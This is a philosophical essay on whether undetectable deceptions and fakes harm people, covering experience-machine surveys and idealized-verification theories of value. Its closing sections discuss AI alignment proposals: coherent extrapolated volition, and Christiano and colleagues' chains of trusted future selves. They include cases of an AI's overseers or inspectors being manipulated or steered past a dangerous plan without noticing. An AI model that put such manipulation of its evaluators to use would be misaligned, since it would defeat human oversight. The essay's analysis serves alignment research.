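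People's explanations for refusing the machine suggest that many do change the story. In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, Weijers (2014) found that 34% of those who refused had rejected one of its assumptions, for instance by worrying that the machine might break down. Others mentioned responsibilities to other people. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Guido Löhr (2018) found that 46% of the philosophers who chose reality, and 39% of the laypeople who did, failed to imagine the case as described. Philosophers' answers to different versions were only slightly more consistent than laypeople's.

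Matthew Silverstein (2000) explains people's refusal to enter the experience machine by arguing that pleasure shapes all our desires. He holds that people come to want real friends because real friends have usually made them happy, and that the desire then persists even without that happiness. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that people who refuse the machine choose the less pleasant option, so the hedonist must appeal to an unconscious desire for pleasure that no one has demonstrated. It finds a weaker version plausible, in which some people may refuse partly because the moment of connecting would be distressing, much as people avoid the dentist.

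Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer (2014) suspect that moral judgment interferes with people's intuitions about Kagan's case. They discuss a similar pair of lives, one real and one simulated, in which only the real one includes achievements that benefit others. People may then prefer the real life because it does more good, rather than because it is better for the person living it.

These explanations weaken the third premise but don't show that it is false. An intuition could still be correct even if it began as a fear of being found out, or if moral feeling strengthens it. Hedonists also need a positive reason to accept the requirement. One is that it would explain why a stone has no well-being, since a stone experiences nothing. But perhaps a being must be conscious to have any well-being, even though some changes in its well-being don't affect its experience.

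### Turning the machine round

People who refuse the machine may be attached to the life they already have, whether or not it is real. In 1994 Adam Kolber proposed testing this by asking people to imagine that they are already connected and to say whether they would leave.

De Brigard (2010), in *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?*, ran a version of this test with three groups of 24 American undergraduates. The students imagined learning from a reliable source that their whole life had taken place inside a machine. The first group learned nothing about their real lives outside it, the second learned that they were really prisoners in a maximum-security prison, and the third learned that they were multimillionaire artists in Monaco. According to The Chronicle of Higher Education, 54% of the first group chose reality, compared with 13% of the second and 50% of the third.

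De Brigard attributes the results to status quo bias, an irrational preference for the way things already are. He argues that the same bias explains why people refuse Nozick's machine, so their refusal is not evidence that they value contact with reality. In a later chapter, *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025), he adds risk aversion as another possible influence.

The groups are too small to settle much. The difference between 54% and 50% is one student, and with 24 people a result of 54% is compatible with a true figure from about 35% to 72%. The prison result can also be easily explained without status quo bias, since a person may value reality but not enough to accept life in prison. Any status quo bias would also have favoured staying in the machine, yet about half of the students who knew nothing about the outside world chose to leave everything familiar. Some may have been curious, but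 others may have cared whether their lives were real.

Weijers tried to design a scenario in which status quo bias would favour neither the machine nor reality. A stranger, Boris, has unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, and nearly all his most enjoyable experiences happened in the machine. He must now choose one or the other for good, and will forget having chosen. Weijers asked 82 people what would be best for Boris himself, ignoring the effects on anyone else, and about 55% chose the machine. Of 79 people who answered a version of Nozick's original question, only 16% said they would connect. Weijers concludes that the Boris scenario gives no strong evidence for or against mental state theories.

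But Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, points out that the people who chose the machine for Boris needn't be hedonists, since they may think reality is good for him but outweighed by so much extra pleasure. He therefore rewrote the scenario so that Boris would be equally happy either way. Of 81 people recruited online, 73 chose the real life. Seven of the eight who chose the machine gave explanations suggesting that they had ticked the wrong box or thought the machine would be safer or more pleasant.

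| Survey and choice | Share choosing reality |
|---|---|
| Weijers, connect to Nozick's machine | 84% |
| De Brigard, leave for an unknown life | 54% |
| De Brigard, leave for prison | 13% |
| De Brigard, leave for wealth in Monaco | 50% |
| Weijers, Boris would be happier in the machine | about 45% |
| Rowland, Boris would be equally happy | 90% |

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy criticizes Rowland for not letting people answer that the two lives are equally good, which is what a hedonist believes. Rowland replies that indifferent people would have divided about evenly between the two boxes. Only one of the 73 participants wrote that the choice made no difference, and most of the explanations expressed the view that reality matters in itself.

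A second criticism is what Weijers and Nicholls call the freebie problem. Someone who is 95% sure that only pleasure matters should still choose the real life, because they give up nothing by doing so and there is a 5% chance that reality is worth something. A large majority for reality therefore doesn't show that people value it much. This is a serious weakness if the aim is to refute hedonism. But the choice between a ring and its perfect copy is also between equal experiences, and Rowland's result suggests that most people would take the original if they gave up nothing for it, though his survey can't show how much they would give up.

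Hindriks and Douven (2018), in *Nozick's experience machine*, found that 29% of people would connect to a machine, while 53% would take a pill that offered pleasant experiences. The pill is more familiar than electrodes and a tank, but it also leaves a person's perception of the world intact. More people may therefore have accepted the pill because they feared the technology less, or because they would keep more contact with reality.

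### Judging a deceived man

Asking people to choose between lives measures what they want for themselves or for Boris. Kneer and Haybron (2024), in *Happiness and well-being*, instead asked people to rate how well a life was going. According to Bronsteen and colleagues, participants in the first two studies read about a man who felt cheerful and satisfied, and rated his life. They then learned that his family and friends secretly despised him, and rated it again.

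His feelings influenced the ratings far more than his real circumstances did, whichever words the researchers used. But his circumstances had a larger effect on judgments of whether he was "doing well" or had a "good life" than on judgments of whether he was "happy". For about two thirds of participants, they had no effect on the judgment of whether he was happy. *The Folk Concept of Happiness, Revisted* (2009) describes an earlier study by Haybron with a similar pattern, in which people judged that a man with catastrophic delusions about his life was happy but lacked well-being.

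People ordinarily seem to think that an undiscovered deception makes a life worse, but much less so than misery would. That would also explain why people choose reality for Boris when he would be equally happy either way, but disagree when the machine would give him much more pleasure.

### Originals and duplicates

Unlike the machine and the betrayal, which involve relationships and achievements, the ring is only an object. In *Children prefer certain individuals over perfect duplicates*, Hood and Bloom (2008) studied whether young children care which of two apparently identical objects they have.

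*Why children love their security blankets*, from the University of Bristol, describes experiments in which researchers showed children a scientific-looking machine that seemed to copy anything placed in it. The machine was a conjurer's cabinet, and an accomplice behind a screen put in the duplicates. In the first study, children were less willing to accept a duplicate of an attachment object, such as the toy they took to bed every night, than a duplicate of another favourite toy. A quarter refused to let the machine copy the attachment object. Most of those who agreed wanted the original back.

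In the second study, the objects were not the children's own. Children often valued an object that had supposedly belonged to Queen Elizabeth II more than an identical copy, which had never belonged to her. They didn't value a silver object more than its copy, which was also silver, so a general dislike of copies is a less likely explanation.

Hood and Bloom suggest that children become attached to individual objects independently of any properties they can perceive. Some of the children may have doubted that the copy was perfect, or feared that the machine would damage the toy. They also knew about the supposed copying. If a parent secretly replaced the toy and the child slept just as well, we couldn't tell from the experiment whether the child had lost anything.

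The adult surveys have the same limit. The researcher always tells participants that the businessman's friends are false or that Boris's life is simulated, although the person in the story doesn't know. Surveys can therefore show whether people care about a difference they've been told about, how much they would give up for it, and whether irrelevant details change their answers, but not whether satisfying the preference would benefit anyone.

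Bronsteen and colleagues still treat ordinary intuitions as evidence for theories of well-being. These intuitions matter most for a theory on which nothing can be good for a person unless she does or could care about it. Even then, the majority's intuitions can't establish what a particular person values, because if 84% of people refuse the machine, the woman with the ring may be among the other 16%.

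### Goodman's two paintings

Nelson Goodman gives a different reason to care about a difference that a person can't see. In *Languages of Art* (1968), he imagines Rembrandt's painting *Lucretia* beside an excellent forgery. A viewer knows which is which from documents and laboratory tests, but she can't tell the paintings apart by looking. Goodman argues that they still differ aesthetically for her now, for three connected reasons:

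1. Her knowledge that one is a forgery is evidence that there may be a visible difference she can learn to see.
2. Looking at the paintings now can therefore help train her to see it.
3. This gives her a reason to look at them differently, which changes her present experience of each.

Goodman's historical example is Han van Meegeren, whose forgeries experts once accepted as paintings by Vermeer. After people knew which paintings were his, they could compare them as a group with real Vermeers and easily see differences that experts had missed.

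For Goodman, a difference between two pictures matters to a viewer if she has evidence that she might someday see it, even if she never does. He adds that nobody can establish just by looking at two pictures that no one will ever be able to tell them apart.

In Goodman's example, the eye can't detect the forgery, but laboratory tests can. His reasoning also applies to a fake that no check can detect in practice, as long as someone has a reason to suspect it. Suppose a forger confesses that one of two paintings in a museum is his but doesn't say which, and every test the museum runs finds nothing. Some possible check would still expose the forgery, and the curators have a reason to keep looking for it. The case is weaker than Goodman's because they don't yet know which painting to look at as the original. If nobody suspects a forgery, the difference can still be discovered, but it doesn't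 yet affect how anyone looks at the paintings.

The reasoning doesn't extend to a fake that is undetectable in principle. No surviving evidence can identify such a fake, and no one can learn to see a difference that no possible check would reveal, so a viewer would be mistaken to hope to find one.

Goodman's argument is also compatible with the experience requirement. In his account, knowing that a painting is a forgery matters because it changes how the viewer looks at the painting. A hedonist can agree and add that the forgery makes no difference to a viewer who never suspects it.

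### When no one is left who knows

In each of the three deceptions, somebody knows the truth, such as the businessman's false friends or whoever runs the experience machine. If the businessman's wife never loved him, that would remain true even if everyone who deceived him died and every trace of what they thought of him disappeared. So anyone who accepts that the deception made his life worse for him has little reason to think that losing the evidence afterwards would make it better.

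The ring case differs from the businessman's because nobody has betrayed the owner's affection. The copy gives her everything she wanted if she cared only about the ring's beauty, its price and the memories it brings back, but if she wanted the ring her grandmother wore, she no longer has it.

Suppose that before the exchange someone offers her $1,000 to accept a perfect copy. She and everyone else will forget the offer, no trace of the exchange will remain, and she will believe she won the money in a lottery. Hedonists think she would be better off accepting, because she would get the same pleasure from the ring, plus any pleasure the money adds.

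She can refuse without disputing this. She may be willing to give up $1,000 worth of her own well-being to keep that particular ring, just as another person might give $1,000 to protect whales that will outlive him. The experience requirement limits what can be good or bad for her, but she can still care about other things. She can act on her concern for the ring only before the exchange, because afterwards she couldn't find out that she had lost it.

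## Whether idealized verification settles what a person values

The ring's owner has to choose between her grandmother's ring and a perfect copy that comes with $1,000. Suppose a friend tells her to imagine that she has run every test on both rings and read every record without making a mistake, and then to ask how much each would be worth to her. The friend is relying on something like the following thesis:

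An outcome has the value for a person that she would give it after running every relevant check without error.

The idealized verification thesis holds that what a person values is settled by how she would value outcomes if she knew the results of all relevant checks. A check is relevant if its result could change how much she values the outcome. The checks must include every physically possible one, even if no one could afford to run it. If they included only the checks people actually run, the thesis would wrongly imply that a jeweller in the 1990s who had only a thermal probe valued moissanite as much as diamond, because the probe couldn't tell them apart.

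The thesis is closely related to full-information theories, which hold that what is good for a person depends on what she would want if she knew the relevant facts. Those theories are usually about well-being, while the thesis covers everything a person values, including things that don't benefit her. Most of the objections apply to both.

### Evidence of a value, or what makes it a value

An ideal verdict could be evidence of what a person values, or it could determine what they value. A good thermometer gives evidence of the temperature, which would be the same if the thermometer broke, whereas the votes in a fair election make one candidate the winner.

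On the evidential reading, the verdict she would reach after every check is excellent evidence of what she values, but it could be wrong. Fumagalli's *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare* quotes a view of this kind, that if people are good judges of what is good for them, their preferences reliably indicate it.

On the constitutive reading, the ideal verdict on how much a person values an outcome makes it true that she values it that much, so the verdict can't be wrong. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, similarly describes subjective accounts of well-being, on which a person's favourable attitudes, which are not themselves true or false, make it true that something is good for her.

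The constitutive reading is appealing partly because it ties the standard to the person. Loeb (1995), in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, finds appealing the idea that a person's good depends on something in herself. If her good were unconnected to anything that motivates her, she could reasonably ask why she should care about it.

### What the thesis gets right

Suppose Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) uses this example to show that giving people what they ask for may not help them. Fred would have asked for box B if he had known where the diamond was, and opening the boxes is enough to correct his mistake.

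The same reasoning applies to the false footage in the vault. The owner values the outcome highly when she sees the footage, but she would not if she reached onto the pedestal and found it empty. The thesis therefore implies that the outcome never had the value she gave it.

Idealized verification treats fakes that no feasible test could find the same way as fakes that a feasible test could find. An ideal checker has unlimited time, so she could try all 2¹²⁸ seeds of a pseudorandom generator or work through a scrambled circuit. This seems right, because the owner of an empty vault has lost her diamond even if the test that would reveal the loss would take longer than the age of the universe.

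An outcome's value does not change when laboratories improve. A buyer in March 1999 who wanted an untreated diamond and unknowingly bought one of GE's treated stones did not get what she wanted. If value depended on the checks people actually ran, the stone would have counted as what she wanted until a laboratory learned to identify the treatment.

People can also be mistaken about whether they would like what they want. Sobel's example is a woman who desperately wants to marry her high school sweetheart without knowing that they are incompatible and the marriage would be doomed. Better information would change her mind, even though her sweetheart is not a fake and she may be right about who he is.

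### Fakes that pass the ideal check

The thesis runs into trouble with fakes that are undetectable in principle:

1. A thief has replaced the ring with an exact copy, and no trace of the exchange survives.
2. Every check gives the same result for the copy as it would for the original.
3. Someone who has only these results to go on would value the two rings equally.
4. According to the thesis, the two rings therefore have the same value for the owner.
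5. But she wants the ring her grandmother wore, so the copy is worth less to her.
6. Therefore, the thesis is false.

The person could turn down the $1,000 without being mistaken about anything. A defender who rejects the fifth step and insists that the difference doesn't matter to her would therefore have to overrule her preference just to save the thesis.

One could also challenge the second step by counting the checks that someone could have run at the time, such as watching the exchange. The table shows how much this helps.

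| Fake | Ideal verdict from checks still possible | Ideal verdict if past checks count |
|---|---|---|
| False footage of an empty vault | Fake | Fake |
| Swapped chair, with the old one in a shed | Fake | Fake |
| Exact copy of the ring, with no surviving trace | Genuine | Fake |
| Swap that no one could ever have observed | Genuine | Genuine |

The last row is hard to illustrate because most swaps happen where someone could have looked. The sealed machine that returns either the diamond or an exact copy is close to an example. Someone might have put a camera inside, but if the event that decides which stone comes out is truly random, it could have gone the other way with the camera there, so we can't say what the camera would have shown on the actual occasion.

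The defender could also drop the third step by giving the ideal judge the facts instead of the results of checks, as full-information theories do. If we suppose that the owner knows about the swap, she will reject the copy, which is the right answer even for the last row of the table. But the theory is then no longer about verification, because the judge knows something that no check could have told her.

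The evidential reading doesn't need any of these repairs. On this reading, the ideal verdict would usually show what she values, but it doesn't when the copy is undetectable, because even the best possible evidence is then misleading.

### Does she reject the copy because it is a copy?

In Plato's *Euthyphro*, Socrates asks whether the gods love pious things because they are pious, or whether the things are pious because the gods love them. We can ask a similar question about the ring. Is the copy worth less to the owner because she would value it less after checking, or would she value it less because it's a copy?

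If we asked her why the copy is worth less to her, she would probably say that her grandmother never wore it. She wouldn't mention her own verdict. This suggests that, as on the evidential reading, her verdict reflects something that already made the copy worth less to her.

A defender of the constitutive reading can reply that the ring is a copy whatever she thinks of it, but that this makes it worth less *to her* only because of her attitude. Similarly, a joke is funny to her because it amuses her, even though she is laughing at the punchline and not at her own laughter.

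This answers the objection well, but it doesn't explain why the *ideal* attitude should be the one that counts. The owner already cares about her grandmother's ring. If that makes the copy worth less to her, the checks only show which ring she has.

The two readings give different answers if checking changes what she cares about. Suppose the relevant information includes everything psychologists know about why people become attached to objects. After learning it, she finds keepsakes silly and would happily take the $1,000. On the constitutive reading, the original ring was never worth more to her than the copy. On the evidential reading, she may have valued it more until what she learned changed her.

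When someone stops wanting a thing after learning more about it, she may have corrected a mistake about what she values, or her values may have changed. A gambler who loses interest after learning the odds has probably discovered that he didn't want what he thought he wanted, while a man who can no longer enjoy music after years of studying acoustics has probably lost something he valued. The view that idealized verification settles what a person values gives us no way to tell these cases apart. Christiano and colleagues also point out that someone may have steered a person's deliberation without her being able to notice.

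### When checking changes the case

A husband values trusting his wife without investigating her. To find out how much this is worth to him under the thesis, we imagine that he runs every relevant check, including reading her letters and having her followed. If he learns that she has always been faithful, he has nothing left to take on trust and may no longer see any point in trusting without proof. If so, the thesis implies that such trust has no value for the actual husband, who never investigated and values it a great deal.

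This mistake is an example of what Shope (1978) named the conditional fallacy in *The Conditional Fallacy in Contemporary Philosophy*. Roughly, a philosopher commits it by explaining a fact in terms of what would happen under some condition, while overlooking that the condition would itself change the fact. Shope finds the fallacy in several philosophers' work, including John Rawls's definition of "good".

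The fallacy doesn't depend on trust. A tourist who knew every street in a city would have no use for a map, but it doesn't follow that a map is useless to a tourist who is lost. Similarly, a patient who knew exactly what was wrong with her wouldn't want a second medical opinion, but a patient who doesn't know might badly need one.

### The informed self as an adviser

The philosopher Peter Railton's version of the theory avoids this mistake by treating the informed self as an adviser. According to *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires* (Shemmer 2011), this version holds that something is good for me if and only if my fully informed self, while contemplating my situation, would want me to want it. The informed self therefore considers what would be good for someone who lacks its knowledge, rather than what it would want for itself.

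The tourist's informed self doesn't need a map but would want the lost tourist to have one. The husband's informed self knows that his wife is faithful, and can want the husband to keep trusting her without investigating. If she were having an affair, his informed self's advice would depend on whether he cared more about having a faithful wife or about being a man who doesn't spy on her.

Shemmer considers four interpretations of Railton's formula and finds three of them inadequate. He argues that the informed self can't want a person to have a desire that would be irrational for her to have. Whether a desire would be rational depends on how she could come to have it. The information the informed self could reliably convey to her therefore limits what it can reasonably want her to want.

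This limit matters for the ring because the informed self, who knows about the swap, might want the owner to stop treasuring the copy. But the owner has every reason to believe that it is her grandmother's ring, and if no trace of the swap survives, she has no reliable way to learn otherwise. If Shemmer is right, the informed self can't reasonably want her to give up her attachment, despite knowing that the ring is a fake.

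An adviser also needs a settled standard to judge by, but some people's preferences change with the choice they make. Bykvist's *Well-Being and Changing Preferences* describes someone who will prefer being unmarried if he marries and being married if he doesn't. Similarly, the husband might wish he had trusted her if he investigates, and wish he had found out if he doesn't. The informed self can predict both regrets, but that doesn't settle which preference it should judge by.

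### A truth that no one can verify

In the husband's case, checking destroys what he values, but he could still check. In 1963, the logician Frederic Fitch published an argument that some truths can't be verified at all. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitch's Paradox of Knowability* (2002), the idea came from an anonymous referee in 1945, whom researchers identified sixty years later as the logician Alonzo Church.

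Suppose that a thief swapped the diamond and that no one ever verifies that he did. This could easily be true. Fitch's argument, applied to the vault, shows that no one could verify it:

1. Suppose someone verifies the whole statement "A thief swapped the diamond, and no one ever verifies that he did."
2. To verify the whole statement, she must verify both halves. She therefore verifies that a thief swapped the diamond.
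3. She also verifies that no one ever verifies the swap. Since verification without error establishes only truths, no one ever verifies it.
4. But she has verified it herself, in step 2. This is a contradiction.
5. Therefore, no one can verify the whole statement.

The difficulty remains even if the thief left fingerprints everywhere, because anyone who finds them makes the second half of the statement false.

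The same argument applies to any truth that no one ever verifies. Anyone who holds that every truth *can* be verified must therefore accept that each truth *is* verified by someone at some time. That is absurd, because if someone empties a jar of sand into the sea before anyone counts the grains, the number was odd or even, but nobody will ever know which. Some philosophers try to avoid this conclusion by changing the rules of logic. Others take the argument as a refutation of verificationism, and Williamson calls it an embarrassment to such theories rather than a paradox.

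Fitch wanted to protect a theory of value much like the one under discussion. On that theory, roughly, something is valuable to a person if there is some truth such that she would desire the thing if she knew that truth. But if a truth is unknowable, her knowing it is impossible. On the usual logic of such conditionals, anything follows from an impossible supposition, so everything would count as valuable to her. Fitch therefore restricted his theory to truths that someone could know.

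The idealized verification thesis has the same problem with some values. A museum director might be able to live with a theft that the police eventually solve, but dread one that nobody ever discovers. Under the thesis, we should ask how bad she would think the undiscovered theft was after verifying it. She can't verify that it will remain undiscovered, so the question has no sensible answer.

But the argument defeats the thesis only for values that mention checking itself. The vault's owner wants her diamond and would mind losing it just as much if the police solved the case. The swap itself can be verified even if no one ever verifies it, because a guard could have looked into the room at the right moment. Under the thesis, we can still ask what she would think of the swap if a guard had seen it.

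It also matters *whose* checking the value refers to. The thief can verify the statement "A thief swapped the diamond, and the owner never finds out." The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a similar example, in which someone watching a card game knows that John has the best hand and that none of the players knows it.

Dorothy Edgington's reply to Fitch extends this to other possible situations. She distinguishes the situation in which someone knows something from the situation the knowledge is about. I may know, without having a tooth pulled, that it would hurt if a dentist pulled it. Likewise, someone in another possible situation might know that in our situation a thief swapped the diamond and no one ever verified it. There is no contradiction, because that person's verification takes place in the other situation.

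Railton's adviser is in much the same position, since this better-informed version of a person knows things about the actual person's situation that the actual person doesn't. If Edgington is right, an adviser could tell the museum director how bad an undiscovered theft would be for her. Williamson objects that it's unclear how someone in a merely possible situation could think about ours in particular. A guard who looked into the room in another possible history would know about the theft in his own history, but nothing connects him to ours.

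Neil Tennant takes a simpler approach and claims only that a truth can be known if knowing it involves no contradiction. This covers the claim that the swap happened, but not the claim that it happened and no one ever verifies it. Critics call the restriction ad hoc, and Williamson has tried to construct a version of the paradox that the restriction doesn't block.

Tennant also notes that Fitch's argument shows, at most, that some truths are unknowable for purely logical reasons. Whether other truths are unknowable because of their subject matter is a separate and more substantial question. If the ring were an undetectable copy, the fact that it's a copy would be a truth of this second kind, since someone could know it without contradiction. Fitch's argument therefore doesn't strengthen the objection to the thesis based on undetectable fakes.

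### Which ideal?

So far, we have assumed that a person would reach a single verdict after running every check. Rosati (1995), in *Full Information Accounts of the Good*, begins with the common thought that we could evaluate our options well if we had enough information about them at the same time. Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argues that full information accounts are unworkable.

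One difficulty is that the order in which a person learns the same facts can affect what she makes of them. Suppose the ring's owner first reads her grandmother's letters, which describe how she wore the ring through a war, and then learns that jewellers have since replaced the stone and half the band. By then she thinks of the ring as her grandmother's companion, and she regards the repairs as part of its story. Now suppose she learns about the repairs first and decides that there is no single object to be attached to. When she then reads the letters, she finds them moving but thinks a copy of the ring would do just as well.

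Giving her all the information at once might avoid this, but a person who absorbed thousands of records in an instant would be so unlike the owner that it's hard to say what she would feel, or why the owner should defer to her.

The kind of information a person has also matters. She may form a different opinion of a way of life by living it than by reading about it. But she can't try every way of life and then compare them, because some require not having had certain other experiences. For example, she can't know firsthand what it is like to spend a whole life in one village, never seeing another place, if she has already seen one.

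Ideal knowledge might also remove the conditions that make something worth having. Murphy (1999) quotes Sobel's claim that the limitations these theories idealize away play a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value as we do. The ring may matter to its owner partly because she is beginning to forget her grandmother's voice. A version of her with a perfect memory would not need a keepsake. Railton's adviser could still recommend that the forgetful owner keep the ring, but the adviser would be judging an attachment she no longer feels.

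Letting the owner choose the ideal herself may not help. Her present self may choose badly, for the same reasons that made us want an ideal judge, and we can't leave the choice to her ideal self without first knowing which ideal self that is. An ideal self's approval of the process that produced her isn't enough either, since someone who comes out of an indoctrination camp may approve of the camp.

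A defender can reply that different ways of idealizing a person often give the same verdict. No sensible order of learning would lead the vault's owner to value an empty pedestal as highly as a diamond. We could therefore say that the ideal verdict settles what a person values when all reasonable idealizations agree, and leaves the question open otherwise. This weaker thesis keeps most of the original's appeal, though "reasonable" still needs explaining. It clearly settles the case of the false footage but perhaps not the case of the ring.

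### Coherent extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky made a similar proposal for humanity as a whole, suggesting that a very powerful AI should aim at our coherent extrapolated volition. A later summary, Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, describes this as what existing people would want the AI to do if they knew everything it knew, could think as fast as it does and consider all the arguments, and had better self-knowledge and self-control. The AI would act on these wishes only to the extent that most people's wishes would predictably agree.

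Yudkowsky anticipated and named some of the problems above. A volition has "spread" when it is unpredictable, for example because it depends on the order in which someone learns things. It has "muddle" when it is inconsistent, as when a person would not want a banana if he got one but would complain if he didn't. "Distance" is how hard it would be to explain the volition to the person as he is now. Fred would immediately agree that he wants box B, so the distance is short. At a long distance, the person would find his own extrapolated wish incomprehensible.

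Yudkowsky wants distance and spread to count much more heavily against a recommendation to act than against a warning not to act. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our unimaginably distant future selves will attach enormous value to cheesecake, for reasons we can't grasp. He thinks this may be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake now, but probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying existing cheesecakes. If humanity's wishes turn out to be too chaotic to extrapolate, an early version of the AI should leave the problem to its programmers or shut down safely rather than guess.

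By the same rule, if some of the ring owner's ideal selves would keep the original and others would take the copy, a cautious helper would leave the ring alone. The owner can accept the exchange later, but she can't reverse it once nobody can tell which ring is which. Caution is a sensible response to an uncertain verdict, but it doesn't settle what she values.

### When all the facts are in

Suppose the ring's owner has a sister, and both of them know that the ring is an exact copy. They agree about its atoms, its price, its history and how each of them feels when she wears it. But one thinks the copy is worth much less than the original, while the other thinks it is worth just as much. Another check wouldn't settle their disagreement, because they already agree about what every check would show.

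The thesis allows different things to be valuable to different people, so this isn't an objection to it. A single person who can't make up her mind is a harder case. The owner might know everything about the copy and still be unsure whether its history matters to her. She could decide either way, and her decision may depend on something as incidental as how well she slept.

When she reaches a verdict, it can't be evidence of a value she already had, because she may not have had one. On the constitutive reading, whatever she concludes is what she values. But if she would have concluded the opposite after a better night's sleep, she seems to be deciding what to value rather than discovering it, and it's hard to see why this verdict should have any special authority over her.

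Diamond buyers face a milder version of the same choice. A laboratory can determine that a customer's stone was grown in a factory, but testing can't settle whether she should mind. She has to consider whether she wanted a beautiful stone or one that formed in the earth, which she may never have thought about.

Many people have already decided what they value by the time they get the facts. If the ring's owner once refused $1,000 to swap it for a perfect copy because she wanted the ring her grandmother wore, she has decided that history matters. She then only needs to find out whether the ring on her finger is the original to know what it is worth to her.

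## Tampering with the person who checks

Suppose the ring's owner once refused an offer of $1,000 and a perfect copy. A jeweller spends a year quietly persuading her that keepsakes are childish, then repeats the offer. He tells her the truth about both rings, the laboratory's instruments work, and she accepts sincerely after careful thought. He has changed how she weighs the evidence without altering the evidence itself.

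Tampering with a judge can be easy or hard to detect, just as a false diamond can. Anyone can see that a guard is drunk. A bribed inspector may pass a routine interview, but his bank records would expose him. The jeweller's campaign to change the owner's views may be hidden in practice, although a friend who kept her old letters could notice how far those views had moved. If no trace survived of what she used to value or of what changed it, no check could expose the change afterwards.

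The victim is badly placed to detect this kind of tampering because she has to use her altered judgment to look for it. More tests of the rings won't help if she no longer cares which one she wears. Even perfect verification therefore reliably serves her original values only if the person who receives the results still has them.

### A chain of trusted selves

Christiano and colleagues want to choose among an AI's plans by using its honest answers to plain questions, and they propose a practical substitute for an ideal judge. A person can judge what happens to her over the next 24 hours, so she can pick a later version of herself whom she trusts. That self can pick another, and the last one can judge the plan. Asking how good a plan's consequences would be is too ambitious, since the answer may depend on concepts that people don't have yet, such as those needed to decide whether an alien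 form of life matters morally.

In their example, an AI is considering whether to lock a door. We can follow the owner through two steps, starting on Monday:

1. The AI predicts a Tuesday self for each choice. The owner asks whether each one has eaten, whether she is hurt and whether anyone has deceived her. The self behind the unlocked door has missed a meal and the other has eaten, so the owner picks the self behind the locked door.
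2. That Tuesday self doesn't exist yet, so the AI predicts what she would say about two possible Wednesday selves. One has spent the day with an honest teacher and the other with a swindler. Both are fed and unharmed, but the swindler has deceived the second, so the Tuesday self picks the first.

After many more steps, the AI predicts how much the final self would like each of the original plans and chooses accordingly. The owner on Monday doesn't need to understand the final self's reasons. At any step, she or a later self may pick another person or a machine instead, for example if she is about to die or thinks someone else would decide more wisely. In a fuller version, each self also says how much she likes what is happening in each possible world, and chooses among probabilities rather than certain outcomes.

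Each self in this chain differs only a little from the self who chose her, whereas an idealized judge learns everything at once. The small steps make it easier to explain why the owner should trust the next self, but different chains could still end in different verdicts.

The proposal assumes that it is fairly easy to keep people safe and reasonably happy while the AI gathers resources for them. It also assumes that people will accept a future in which AI systems provide the basics and mostly wait for humans to work out what else is good, and that both the AI and the people can reason competently about the arrangement.

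Christiano and colleagues think an AI mainly has to keep people safe and preserve their ability to act on whatever they eventually conclude. They don't expect it to predict a distant self's opinions in detail. If it can work out how a rival AI might gain power, it should also be able to tell that people would object to losing theirs.

### Small errors along the chain

Each choice of a successor may introduce a small error. Suppose each daily choice has a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing something important from the person's values, and no later self repairs the loss. The chance that nothing has been lost after a year is 0.999³⁶⁵, or about 69%. After ten years it is less than 3%.

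Christiano and colleagues accept this risk because they think people can't avoid it. What a person does today already affects who she will be tomorrow, so anyone who hopes to grow wiser depends on a similar chain. She can be as cautious about change with an AI's help as without it.

This is a good reply to someone who thinks ordinary life is safe and delegation isn't. But ordinary life doesn't usually include a search for the plan that wins the most favourable final verdict. Errors that arise by chance would partly cancel out, but if a search selected for a favourable verdict, the errors could all favour it.

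The vault guard could catch gradual tampering by keeping the original baseline, but the owner's first self is less useful as a baseline because her later selves are supposed to learn. A large difference between her first and last selves may mean that she has grown wiser or that someone has misled her.

### What the local questions miss

The questions in the chain, like the one about the swapped chair, are only about whether the usual explanation is true. Christiano and colleagues use several cases to show where such questions stop helping.

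In the first case, Alice asks Bob for a random number between 1 and 10, and he answers "7". Tiny machines in his brain led him to this answer by influencing a neuron. People don't expect such a choice to have any explanation beyond chance, so the AI may call it random. It treats the machines' unfamiliar workings the same way as the unfamiliar chemistry of neurons.

Now Alice asks for the capital of France and Bob says "Paris". People can explain this by saying that he learned the answer and remembers it. If someone has replaced that part of his brain with a machine that computes the answer, the usual explanation is false, and a truthful AI must not give it.

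The distinction depends on what people understand, not on how much harm the interference does. If inspectors used Bob's random number to choose which of ten plans to examine, whoever controlled the machines could steer the inspectors away from the dangerous one.

In another case, a brilliant marketer designs a ten-second advertisement to increase the number of paperclips in the world. Five years after watching it, a person decides that paperclips are wonderful and devotes herself to making them. She can examine all of her thinking over that time and find nothing wrong. She was fed and unharmed each day, and we can suppose that the advertisement contained no false statement.

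The last case has no manipulator. Someone slightly changes the composition or pressure of the air. People feel well at first, but their thinking slowly deteriorates. By the time the effects are large, people's concerns differ so much from today's that an outsider can't tell anything has gone wrong.

| Case | Do the local questions flag it? |
|---|---|
| Happy people appear on camera, but everyone is dead | Yes |
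| A machine in Bob's brain computes "Paris" | Yes |
| Machines influence Bob's choice of "7" | No |
| An advertisement leads to a love of paperclips years later | No |
| Altered air slowly derails people's thinking | No; they might learn that the air had changed, but not what it would do to them |

An AI could address these gaps directly if it could report whether the person's decision had been influenced by something she would disapprove of. Christiano and colleagues doubt that the methods they study could produce such an AI. They rely instead on subtle manipulation being rare unless someone carefully chooses actions to cause it.

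### Asking the other versions of oneself

Before the person sees the paperclip advertisement, she could just as easily see any of many others. She doesn't know how they would affect her values, so she has no strong preference among the future selves who watched them. Nearly all of those selves would think that filling the world with paperclips was a bad outcome, and only the one who saw this particular advertisement would approve.

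Christiano and colleagues therefore suggest judging a plan by the average verdict of many possible future selves whose lives look equally acceptable to the person now. Suppose 1,000 such selves each saw a different advertisement. The one who saw the marketer's advertisement gives the paperclip outcome a score of 100, and the other 999 give it −10. The average is −9.89, so the AI should avoid the outcome. This method doesn't require anyone to know how the manipulation works, or even that it occurred.

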